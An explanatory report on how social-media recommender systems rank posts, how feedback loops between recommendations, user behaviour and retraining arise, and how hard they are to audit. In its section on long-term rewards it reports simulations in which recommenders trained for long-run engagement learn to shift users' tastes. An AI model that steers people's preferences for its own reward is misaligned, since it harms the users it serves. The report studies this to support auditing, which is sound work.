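# Governing and auditing AI-driven recommendation systems whose feedback loops are hard to observe

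## How a platform decides what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks the items each person sees, drawing on far more material than anyone could look through. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and they suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. They learn from how people respond to the items on their screens, so what a platform shows this month affects the data it uses to choose what to show next month. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that researchers were not close to observing such loops fully, partly because their methods were immature and partly because platforms gave them too little access. These gaps make the systems harder to govern and audit.

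Companies keep many details of their recommendation systems private, but their engineers discuss the general design at conferences, and Narayanan found that platforms are far more alike than different. A platform's *recommendation policy* is the rule that determines which items it shows to which user, and in what order. Engineers write part of this rule by hand, and models learn the rest from data.

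### One post, four stages

Suppose someone posts a short video about repotting tomato plants, and an hour later a keen gardener who does not follow them opens the app. Whether the gardener sees the video depends on four stages: gathering candidates, ranking, filtering and final assembly. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) describe these stages for the main feed on X, using code the company has published. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy compared five large platforms for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found much the same pipeline on all of them, though they count three stages and do not treat filtering as a separate one.

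Scoring every post for every visitor would take far too long, so a platform first gathers candidates with a quick, rough method that cuts the pool to a size a slower, more accurate model can handle. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes a cut from potentially millions of items to about 500. X gathers about 1,700 posts. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), Instagram uses a lightweight model to keep about 700 posts from accounts the user follows, then scores about 500 of them.

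The tomato video cannot get in by that route because the gardener does not follow its author. X finds posts from unfamiliar accounts by modeling people's interests and interactions. It might find the video, for example, because the gardener has liked many of the same posts as people who have already watched it. If no retrieval method picks the video up, the ranking model will never score it, however good it is.

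To rank candidates, a model first estimates how likely the viewer is to react to each one in each of several ways. Most ranking models learn to predict what is usually called *engagement*, meaning the reactions that a platform records, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. The default ranking model in X's code predicts 15 kinds of engagement. Meta says that Facebook's feed has more than 100 prediction models, which draw on thousands of signals. Some of Instagram's predictions are very specific, such as how likely the user is to turn on the sound for a video, or whether the first post will keep them in the feed for the rest of the session.

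In Narayanan's simplified account, a platform decides what to show a user by looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. It relies mostly on past behaviour because that data is so plentiful. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

The system combines the predictions into a single score, and hand-written rules can then adjust it. With the default settings in X's code, a post from an account that the viewer does not follow keeps only 0.75 of its score. A reply loses a further quarter, which leaves a stranger's reply with 0.5625 of what the model's predictions earned it. The tomato video is not a reply, so it would keep three quarters. (X may run different values in production.)

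Filtering removes posts that are too old, that the viewer has already seen, or that the platform has flagged as unsafe. On X, some filters, including the 48-hour age limit, run before ranking, and others run after it. A platform can also push a doubtful post down the feed instead of removing it, but the effect on reach can be hard to predict. In Narayanan's simulation, a 10% cut in the chance that a user would see a post barely changed how far it spread, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures come from a toy model, but the mechanism is plausible wherever people reshare posts, because people who don't see a post can't reshare it.

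Final assembly turns the ranked list into a feed. A pure ranking would often bunch together posts from one favourite account, so platforms add rules for variety. Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card*, from 2022, gives the example of showing no more than three posts in a row from the same account. Platforms also insert advertisements and suggested accounts at this stage, and sometimes posts that staff want to promote. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy cite leaked TikTok documents about "heating", in which employees boosted chosen videos until they reached a certain number of views. The gardener sees the tomato video in fourth place, just above an advertisement for compost, without knowing about any of these steps.

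### From predictions to a score

The usual way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum. The system multiplies the probability of each action by a number that stands for how much the platform values that action, and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each *p* is the model's predicted probability that this viewer will take a given action on this post, and each *w* is the weight of that action. In the version of Facebook's formula that Narayanan reconstructed from leaked documents, people set the weights.

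A small example shows how much depends on the weights. The tomato video competes with an angry post about a ban on garden hoses, and the platform predicts only likes, replies and shares. The invented numbers below give the chances in 1,000 that the gardener will take each action. A like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 5.

| Post | Like | Reply | Share | Score if a reply weighs 3 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
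|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato video | 20 | 1 | 2 | 20 + 3 + 10 = **33** | 20 + 10 + 10 = **40** |
| Hose-ban post | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 + 12 + 5 = **22** | 5 + 40 + 5 = **50** |

Raising the weight on replies from the lower value to the higher one puts the angry post first instead of the video, even though the gardener's tastes, the posts and the model's predictions stay the same. The order flips once a reply counts for more than about 6.7 likes.

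In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum meant to favour friends and family over media and brands. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. The company realised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that the 2020 change helped posts that provoke people into commenting, but the leaked documents do not show whether it did.

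Weights can also lower a post's score. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, Narayanan's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a large weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a user marking a tweet as uninteresting. It adds that platforms adjust their weights frequently, so a published list soon goes out of date. The code that X released in January 2026 still computes the final score as a weighted combination of predictions, which come from a transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models), according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*.

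Platforms rank by engagement, such as likes, because they can measure it within seconds and link it to a particular post. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about whether people will still be glad to use the app in a year, but it cannot trace either back to a single post. Engagement is therefore a proxy for these goals, and ranking by it can promote posts that don't serve them. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time. Some platforms also ask users what they value. Facebook surveys people about whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers to make predictions about other posts.

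### What people decide and what they delegate

In 2010 Facebook ranked its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, and engineers wrote every part of it. They decided how to calculate a user's closeness to the person posting, how much more a photo should count than plain text, and how quickly an item should sink with age. Machine learning later took over most of this. Engineers no longer had to decide that photos should count more than text, because a model could learn that one user responds to photos and another to events. They still set the weight of each type of interaction. They also kept a multiplier for closeness, apparently to preserve a preference for friends and family that engagement alone would not have produced.

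An *AI component* is a learned model, possibly a language model, that carries out part of a platform's recommendation policy, such as labelling, retrieving or ranking posts. When a platform *delegates* part of its policy to a model, people still choose the objectives (which actions to predict and how much weight to give each) and the limits (what to filter out and how many posts in a row one account may have). The model makes the individual judgements, which are far too many for employees to review.

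The split can extend to questions of value. In early 2021 Facebook trained models to classify posts as good or bad for the world, using users' survey answers as the training data. No one at the company wrote down what "good for the world" meant. People still made the final decision about what to deploy. The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but users opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker one.

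Language models let platforms automate more kinds of judgement. For example, X's code has a place for labels from Grok, the company's own language model, that mark posts as spam or violent. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call that the company was working on merging large language models with the recommendation systems of Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

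Delegation also allows the policy to change without anyone editing a rule. *Retraining* updates a model on newer records of what users did, and a *retraining cycle* is one pass from recommendations through user behaviour to an updated model. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) points out that retraining can happen with little or no human oversight, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms do it. If gardeners start replying to angry posts about hose bans, the next version of the model will predict more such replies, and those posts will rank higher even though nobody has changed the weights.

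When staff want to change something, they usually try it on some of the users first. An *A/B test* assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares the results. To choose between 3 and 10 as the weight for a reply, a platform might give each setting to a million people for two weeks, then compare how often each group opened the app. Because users are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, so a clear difference between them is good evidence of the weight's effect. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) describes such tests as a far better way to study a recommender's effects than anything available to outsiders. It also notes that companies mostly use them to find the version that keeps people on the platform.

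### Who can see what

The gardener sees one feed, but not the hundreds of posts the platform left out or the feed that different weights would have produced. The platform can examine both, while everyone else depends on what the law requires it to share or what it chooses to share.

| Who | What they can see | What they normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own feed, some settings, sometimes a short explanation of why a post appeared | Other people's feeds, the rejected candidates, the score |
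| Platform | What it showed to whom, how each person reacted, every model version and weight, the results of its experiments | How the same people would have behaved under a policy it never tried |
| Regulator | Public documents, plus the explanations and data that the law lets it demand | Whatever it has no power to demand, or does not know to ask for |
| Outside researcher | Public posts, records from volunteers, feeds collected with test accounts, any data or code that the platform releases or the law opens up | Most exposure records, model versions and internal experiments |

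The gap between the platform's row and the others is wide. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy argue that an independent agency can crash-test a car or count road deaths, but nobody outside the large platforms can collect meaningful data on the outcomes of feeds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, from March 2025, gives an idea of what is missing. It recommends that platforms publish the sources of their input data, the weights in their ranking formulas, the measures by which they judge their own product teams, and the results of experiments that exempt some users from design changes for a year or more.

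The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some rights to inspect platforms. Its strictest duties fall on *very large online platforms*, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create and undergo independent audits. They must also give *vetted researchers*, who are approved by a national regulator, access to certain non-public data.

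More data will not necessarily be the right data. Pedreschi and colleagues observe that existing studies typically record what users chose but not what the platform had recommended beforehand. To follow the process properly, researchers need the recommendations, the users' reactions and the retraining that followed, for the same people over many rounds. A platform could in principle assemble this record from its own logs. Without it, it is hard for anyone outside the company to tell what the recommendation policy does to people over time.

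## What a feedback loop is and why it is hard to see

In a *feedback loop*, recommendations influence what people do, their behaviour becomes training data, and the retrained system makes the next recommendations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way. There is no loop if people would click on the same things whatever the platform showed them, or if the platform never retrains.

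Ordinary personalisation needs only part of this cycle. The gardener likes gardening videos, so the platform shows more of them. This is personalisation even if the videos never change what the gardener does. A feed can also have a one-off effect. If the platform moves gardening posts to the top, people will probably click on more of them that day, simply because they see more. This becomes a loop once the next version of the model learns from the extra clicks and ranks gardening posts higher still.

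In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with several kinds of recommender. When they trained the recommenders only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level that ideal recommendations would have produced. When they retrained the recommenders in every round, the choices kept growing more alike.

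A filter bubble is one possible result of a feedback loop. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses "filter bubble" for the narrow selection a recommender makes and "echo chamber" for a change in someone's interests after repeated exposure. Other researchers often treat the two terms as synonyms, according to *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024). The survey reviews 144 studies and lists nine possible outcomes of recommender systems, including filter bubbles, polarisation and concentration (a few items getting most of the attention).

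A platform could also create a filter bubble without any loop, for example by only showing people the topics they picked when they signed up. And in some loops, a prediction makes itself wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it up.

### How a small push can grow

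A simple model, which is only an illustration and does not describe any real platform, helps to explain why loops matter:

x(n+1) = d + g·x(n)

Here x(n) is the change in a topic's share of the feed after n retraining cycles, in percentage points. The push, d, is a small, steady influence in the topic's favour, perhaps from a new ranking rule. The *loop gain*, g, is the fraction of a change in the feed that returns as a further change after one retraining cycle.

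Suppose the rule adds 2 points of gardening posts and the gain is 0.8. The shift after the first cycle is 2 points. People respond to the extra posts, and retraining turns their response into another 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, for a total of 3.6. After the third cycle, the total is 4.88. Each increase is smaller than the last, and the shift approaches d/(1−g) = 10 points, five times the original push. If the platform then drops the rule, the shift fades, with about 5 points remaining after three cycles.

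The final size of the shift depends heavily on the gain. With a gain of 0.5 the shift would level off at 4 points, and with 0.9 it would level off at 20. At 1 or above, the shift in the formula grows without limit. A negative gain, as in the traffic example, shrinks the push.

Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that, for an equation of the same form, two consecutive updates are enough to work out the gain. In the example, the shift grows by 1.6 points and then by 1.28, so the gain is 1.28/1.6 = 0.8. But the method fails if anything else changes in the meantime. If spring arrives and the push rises from 2 to 2.5 points in the third cycle, the shift reaches 5.38 instead of 4.88. The same calculation then gives a gain of 1.11, which would wrongly suggest a runaway loop.

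Real loops are approximately linear only for a short time. A topic can't fill more than 100% of a feed, so its growth must eventually slow. In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, purchases concentrated on popular items quickly at first, then more slowly. People may also tire of a topic, which lowers the gain as the topic's share rises. The gain probably differs between users and between posts too, and one person's reshares can change other people's feeds. A gain measured for a small change is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of a large one.

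### Three worlds with the same clicks

Suppose a user clicks on 100 posts in a month, 80 about gardening and 20 about cooking. The user may have a lasting preference for gardening. Or the user may have no preference, but the platform shows gardening posts 80% of the time. Or the user may have been indifferent at first and come to prefer gardening after seeing a lot of it. The figures below are invented and are listed with gardening first and cooking second.

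| World | Clicks this month | Posts shown this month | Clicks per 100 posts shown | Clicks per 100 posts shown two years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting taste | 80 / 20 | 500 / 500 | 16 / 4 | 16 / 4 |
| No preference | 80 / 20 | 800 / 200 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Acquired taste | 80 / 20 | 500 / 500 | 16 / 4 | 10 / 10 |

The clicks are identical in all three worlds, so an analyst who has only click logs cannot tell the worlds apart. For the same reason, a model that learns from clicks alone will favour gardening in all three.

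An analyst can use exposure logs, which record what the platform showed, to identify a user with no preference, because that user clicks on one post in ten whatever the topic. This assumes that the posts were equally prominent, since people click more on whatever comes first. But this month's logs look the same whether a taste is long-standing or acquired, so to tell the two apart, the analyst needs a record that goes back to before the taste changed.

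Even a long record leaves some doubt about what caused a user's interest in gardening, because the user may have bought a house with a garden. The platform can settle this by showing more gardening posts to a random half of a group of similar users. If only that half develops a taste for gardening, the exposure caused it. In every case, the analyst is missing the *counterfactual*, meaning what the same users would have done under a different recommendation policy.

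Real logs are messier than the table. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited a mobile news app using six months of its internal records. For 11,440 clicks, Park could check whether the article was on the list of recommendations the app had generated for that user that day. It was on the list for only 11.29% of those clicks, compared with the 9.13% expected if the app had drawn each list at random from everything it recommended that day. Most clicks came through other parts of the app, especially its headline sections.

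The app's logs did not record whether users had looked at the recommendations, or whether a click came before or after the list appeared. The app also kept only the latest version of each user's stated preferences, so Park could not trace how those preferences had changed. Access to internal data therefore does not guarantee an answer, though an app built around a single feed might have clearer records.

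### Loops that don't change anyone's tastes

A feedback loop can distort a system's estimates of people's behaviour even when that behaviour does not change. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear example. It models a police officer who visits one of two districts each day. The officer chooses the district at random, with odds that depend on past crime records, and adds any crime found there to those records.

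If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on luck and on the records the system started with, so the system never detects that they are equal.

This example works like the no-preference world, with patrols in place of posts. An officer who spends 90% of days in one district and the rest in another will record nine times as much crime in the first, even if both are equally safe. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding 90% of the records from the district that gets 90% of the visits and 10% of the records from the other, which here leaves equal numbers from each. They tested this in simulations based on data from Oakland, California. Given the crime rates in two districts, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the one with more crime. The uncorrected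 model eventually sent all of them there, while the corrected model came close to the right split. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the problem but did not remove it.

A platform that records what it shows can make a similar correction by counting clicks per post shown, but it still learns nothing about how users would react to posts it never shows them.

Chaney and colleagues also kept their simulated users' tastes fixed. With repeated retraining, users' choices became more similar but no more useful to them. The users who benefited least were generally those whose behaviour moved closest to that of similar users, likely because the recommenders treated clicks they had caused as evidence of taste.

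The same confusion can spoil tests of new systems, because data collected under one recommender makes similar recommenders look better than they are. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to at least log information about the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour.

How bad the effect gets depends on the algorithm. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulated repeated retraining with eight algorithms and users who picked at random from 30 recommendations. Some algorithms favoured popular items more over time, which a test at a single moment would miss. Adjusting the rankings to give less popular items a better chance could have a lasting effect.

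### Loops that do

Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind simulated how recommendations could change people's interests. A user's interest in an item usually rose after a click and fell when the user saw the item and ignored it. Each recommender chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Every recommender that tried to match the user's interests soon narrowed its selection to about five items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed with it. A recommender that chose at random changed interests much more slowly.

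Better predictions made the drift in the user's interests worse. A recommender given the user's exact interests changed them faster than recommenders that had to learn them by trial and error. Adding new items to the pool quickly enough could stop the drift, provided the recommender kept showing them to the user.

In the paper's linear version, interest follows the same kind of equation as the loop model above. It settles if the gain is between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if the gain is above 1. But Jiang and colleagues chose the rules by which interests change, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe real users' interests directly. Their results show what would happen if real interests followed these rules, which is a reason to measure whether they do.

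### Why accurate predictions prove little

A prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Let ε be how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly a change in the data affects training, and γ how sharply the training loss rises as a model moves away from its best fit. Retraining is sure to converge if εβ/γ is below 1. Each cycle then leaves at most that fraction of the remaining distance to the stable model, so the ratio plays a similar role to the loop gain. If the condition fails, retraining may never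 settle.

The point where retraining settles is called performatively stable. The model there is the best fit to the data its own predictions produce, so retraining no longer changes it. A different model might still do better once the platform deployed it and people reacted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a company collects there give it no reason to doubt its model.

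They also point out that a platform can improve its predictions by learning what people like or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For the user with no preference, a model might predict that 80% of clicks will go to gardening. If the platform then fills 80% of the feed with gardening posts, the prediction comes true. An auditor who checked only the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

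### Is it just what people want?

The rival view is that most apparent loops are simply demand: people want certain things, and feeds follow. There is some evidence for this. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. Pedreschi and colleagues cite research by Cho and others on YouTube, which found that recommendations can contribute to political polarisation, but mainly by way of users' own preferences. (Researchers can also use scripted accounts to separate the two influences, as in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023).)

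Simulations can also make users' ordinary habits look like effects of an algorithm. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, with monthly retraining. On Last.fm, users who relied more on recommendations ended with more varied listening than those who relied on them less. But variety fell over time at every level of reliance, and comparing users only at the end would have missed this decline.

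But those levels included zero, where users ignored all recommendations. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were items that were already popular or that they had consumed before. So the decline must be partly due to habits the researchers built into the simulation.

Hardt gives the rival view theoretical support. Suppose that clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Hardt proves that repeated retraining eventually ranks items by quality, even if weaker items start on top. Each cycle keeps only 90% of the remaining error, while quality shifts the ranking in the same direction every time. The correction can be slow, with about a third of the initial error left after ten cycles.

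This result is compatible with the policing model because the two systems learn from different things. The officer's system counts crimes, so more visits mean more records. Hardt's system predicts the outcome for each item separately, so showing an item more often does not by itself raise its prediction. The result also assumes that the platform never completely stops showing any kind of item, and that exposure does not change what people value.

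The ranking can still go wrong if display affects some items more than others. In Hardt's equations, an item's prediction settles at its quality divided by one minus its gain. A video with a quality of 10 and a gain of 0.5 would settle at 20, while a worse one with a quality of 8 and a gain of 0.8 would settle at 40.

The main weakness of the demand view is that earlier recommendations may have shaped people's current preferences. Researchers who measure choices at only one moment will count a taste acquired from the feed as demand. But tastes also change for many reasons unrelated to recommendations, so researchers can make the opposite mistake of attributing those changes to the feed.

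### What evidence would decide

Pedreschi and colleagues use the term *human-AI coevolution* for the process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. They call for linked records of recommendations, users' reactions and retraining. With the recommendations, researchers could identify the user who clicks on gardening only because the feed is full of it. A long history of reactions would show whether the user had that interest from the start. The retraining records would show when the platform retrained its algorithm on those reactions and what it changed as a result. Researchers need this information to estimate the loop gain.

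Public data fall far short of this. Barlacchi and colleagues used what they believe are the only two large public datasets that track people's consumption over a long period without relying on ratings. After filtering, they had 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners. The Last.fm data covered 2006 to 2008. The datasets list what people bought or played, but not what the companies recommended to them.

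Linked records would narrow down the explanations, but an experiment would be more convincing. A platform could randomly divide similar users into three groups. One would keep the current feed. In the other two, the share of gardening posts would rise by 2 percentage points, but the platform would retrain the model for only one group and leave the other group's model frozen. Each group would need its own model, trained only on its members' clicks.

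If the demand view is right, both groups with extra gardening posts should stay about 2 points above the group that kept the original feed. If the loop gain is 0.8, the frozen-model group's lead should stay at 2 points while the retrained group's lead climbs towards 10. The platform could then give everyone the same balanced feed. If the retrained group still clicked on a larger share of the gardening posts it saw than the original-feed group did, its tastes would have changed. If that difference disappeared at once, the loop would have changed only what people saw, not what they liked.

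## How AI components can speed up the loop

Four claims support the view that AI components speed up feedback loops. Models update faster than people revise rules. People follow recommendations more closely when predictions are better. One model's labels and profiles become training data for another. Finally, a system rewarded for long-term engagement may get more reward by changing its users than by serving them. Each claim could be true without the others, and most of the evidence comes from simulations.

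### Faster cycles and stronger cycles

In the loop model, a platform can speed up the shift by retraining more often or by raising the loop gain, with different effects. Suppose again that a new rule adds 2 percentage points of gardening posts and the gain is 0.8, so the shift approaches 10 points. It reaches about 9 points within 11 cycles. That takes 11 weeks with weekly retraining and 11 days with daily retraining, but the final shift is the same. Raising the gain from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the final shift.

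| Retraining | Gain | Final shift | Time to reach 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.8 | 10 points | 11 weeks |
| Daily | 0.8 | 10 points | 11 days |
| Weekly | 0.9 | 20 points | 22 weeks |
| Daily | 0.9 | 20 points | 22 days |

The stronger loop takes more cycles to settle because it grows larger, but it reaches any given size sooner. For example, it reaches 9 points after 6 cycles, while the weaker loop takes 11.

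Faster cycles matter mostly because people review systems on a slower schedule. A team that reviews its feed every four weeks would find a shift of 5.9 points under weekly retraining and could still step in. It would find almost the full 10-point shift under daily retraining.

Moving from weekly to daily cycles would probably speed up the loop less than sevenfold, though. A day brings roughly a seventh as many new clicks as a week, and a habit may take longer than a day to form, so each daily cycle would probably feed back less of the change than a weekly one.

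### How often models update

Pedreschi and colleagues argue that people and machines now influence each other faster than ever, partly because systems can be retrained with so little oversight. This is plausible compared with the hand-written formulas of 2010, but the claim is weaker for language models, because the recommenders they replace also learned from data and could be retrained automatically. Outsiders cannot tell whether a new component has shortened the cycle without knowing platforms' retraining schedules.

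Adding a large model might even lengthen the feedback loop, since large models cost more to run. In one simulation from 2026, using GPT-4o to write profiles of about 34,000 Amazon book readers cost $122.40 per round. At that rate, refreshing a billion profiles would cost around $3.6 million each time. Cheaper models would reduce the cost, but a platform might still refresh such profiles less often than it retrains its ranking model.

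### Whether better prediction raises the gain

The loop gain is how much people's behaviour changes when the feed changes, multiplied by how much the feed changes when their behaviour does. An AI component could raise the first factor by selecting posts that people find hard to resist, or the second by changing the feed more in response to each click.

The best support for this claim is a simulation by Jiang and colleagues. When the recommender had a more accurate model of users' interests, it changed those interests faster, though the researchers chose the simulation's rules.

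Holzleitner and colleagues got more mixed results from 50 rounds of simulated retraining. Two of their most accurate algorithms, both fairly simple, recommended a comparatively small part of the catalogue. The two neural networks covered much more of it, but one of them was mediocre at prediction. More accurate algorithms therefore often recommended less variety, but the more complex models were not the most accurate. The study can't show whether accuracy makes people more likely to follow recommendations, because its users picked at random from the lists they got.

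Better prediction could also lower the loop's gain. A model that counts clicks per post shown would no longer classify the user with no preference as a gardening enthusiast. The effect on the gain depends heavily on what the model learns to predict, as well as on its accuracy.

### When models write the training data

A conventional recommender learns mostly from user behavior. A language model can add information that doesn't come from that behavior, such as a guess about someone's occupation, and the next model may learn from it. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulates what happens when such information is fed back into the system.

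Language models had three roles. An *augmenter* reads a user's history and predicts which of two items that nobody has tried the user would prefer. The system then adds that choice to its training data. A *representer* writes profiles of users and items, including a user's likely age, occupation and favourite genres. A *recommender* names the items to show. The first two roles used GPT-4o, and the third used OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022.

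The researchers tested each role on film ratings from MovieLens, book reviews from Amazon and business reviews from Yelp. They trained the systems on the earlier part of each dataset and divided the rest into five periods. In each period, a system recommended as many items to each active user as that person had actually consumed. The simulation counted the recommended items as consumed and retrained the system on the enlarged dataset.

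A *mixing coefficient* sets the share of new records that come from recommendations. At 1.0, the main setting, users take everything the system offers. At 0.5, half of the new records come from their actual choices.

The representer made errors from the start, which the researchers could measure because the MovieLens data include users' real ages, genders and occupations. It got 93.16% of occupations wrong, along with 73.68% of ages and 25.35% of genders. It described many users as film critics, an occupation that is not in the dataset. A model can't reasonably be expected to infer a person's job from the films they like, but these wrong answers fed into later training. When the researchers repeated the task with identical inputs, the inferred age changed for about a fifth of the users.

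The recommender also invented about 4% of the films it recommended, 7% of the books and 13% of the Yelp businesses, including one called "BistroChili's".

Park and colleagues measured bias towards popular items with a *popularity gap*, the average popularity of what a system recommended to a user minus that of what the user consumed. In the first period, the augmenter and the representer raised popularity bias on all three datasets. The recommender left it about the same or slightly lower, perhaps because the invented items made its lists look more varied. The gap then generally grew over the five periods.

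Other errors mostly persisted, which is a problem in itself, but they did not grow much. The error rate for occupations stayed above 93%, and the share of MovieLens users whom the profiles described as male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%.

The recommender represents each user as a point in a mathematical space where similar users should be close together. Park and colleagues divided the MovieLens users into two groups by their final positions, then traced the same people back through earlier periods. The distance between the centres of the groups rose over time from 3.73 to 9.29. LightGCN, a conventional recommender that learns from patterns of interaction, showed much weaker separation or none.

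The two groups had watched nearly the same mix of genres and received a similar mix of popular and obscure films, even though their separation looks like polarisation. The distances also have no natural unit, and sorting people by where they ended up makes some separation likely, though the same is true for LightGCN. The researchers suspect that the system had come to rely on its own earlier output. For 86% to 92% of users, the model gave the most attention to an item that the system had put in their history.

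With a mixing coefficient of 0.5, meaning that half of the records were real, that share fell to between 45% and 65%, and the other problems generally weakened too. One measure of accuracy, the share of users' real choices that the recommender found, rose by 23.74%, whereas it had fallen by up to 6.19% over the five periods in the main setting. A moderate supply of real choices therefore prevented much of the deterioration.

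Park and colleagues describe the fully model-driven setting as a stress test, not a realistic deployment. They repeated the content-writing stage with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B and found similar kinds of errors, but they ran the main five-period experiments on the older models. The overall trends stayed the same when they changed the number of periods, which also changed how often the systems retrained. *EchoTrace* provides good evidence that model-written data can distort a feedback loop, but much weaker evidence that it speeds one up.

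The same problem can arise when AI writes the posts. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, cites a study in which learning from AI-generated content amplified source bias, a ranking model's tendency to treat AI-written and human-written material differently.

### Rewarding the long term

A recommender trained to maximise the chance of the next click has little incentive to influence what its users will be like in a year. If it is instead trained to maximise clicks over a whole year, it might get more of them by making users easier to please. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever raises the reward.

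*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that such an incentive can surface even when engineers think they have excluded it. In one test, a program plays repeated rounds against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. A program that optimizes only for the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary versions almost never did.

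The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now learned to cooperate, although their stated objective had not changed. Copies that happened to invest in the future scored better, so they survived.

In a toy news recommender, the same training method made users' interests drift faster and further. The effect appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which gives some support to the claim about better prediction. The drift itself was built into the model, in which showing people an article always increased their interest in its topic. Moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own investment, largely fixed the problem in the first test but did not work well for the news recommender.

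A company that runs many A/B tests and keeps whichever version holds users longest selects in a similar way. This could produce a system that changes its users even if each model predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility suggests that an auditor should ask how a company chooses between models as well as what each model optimises.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender trained for long-term engagement and a short-sighted one. The long-term system produced more engagement, scoring 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers valued the same choices by the tastes users had started with, the long-term system's choices were nearly worthless, scoring −0.08 against 1.99 for the short-sighted system.

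The short-sighted system also changed people's tastes, but less. With a penalty for moving tastes away from where they started, or from where random recommendations would have led them, the long-term system's engagement fell to 5.28 and its score when judged by people's original tastes rose to 6.21.

People often welcome changes in their tastes, such as learning to love opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will sometimes apply to harmless changes, and they intended it to flag unusual shifts for a closer look. They also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-term system would act on its incentive to change people. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice.

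Later work at Pinterest tested a long-term objective on a real platform. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes live A/B tests that rewarded home-feed recommendations for leading to deeper sessions, using actions such as downloads and screenshots. Weekly active users rose by 0.1%, and in a month-long experiment total time spent rose by 0.35%.

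These gains are small, though they could be worth a lot to a large company. They were also uneven across users. One test improved the overall figures for the home feed, but longer measurement found negative trends in engagement and retention among less regular users. The reported results cover what people did on Pinterest, not whether their tastes changed, so the main worry remains untested.

### How AI components can damp the loop

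An AI component can also bring in information that does not come from clicks. A language model could read a request such as "fewer posts about hose bans" and act on it, even if the user has been replying angrily to those posts for months. If a platform gave half the weight to such requests, and the requests did not change with the feed, a gain of 0.8 would fall to 0.4 and the final shift from 10 points to about 3.3. This benefit depends on the model using what people have said, and a model that guesses at their preferences, as the representer in *EchoTrace* did, may add errors instead.

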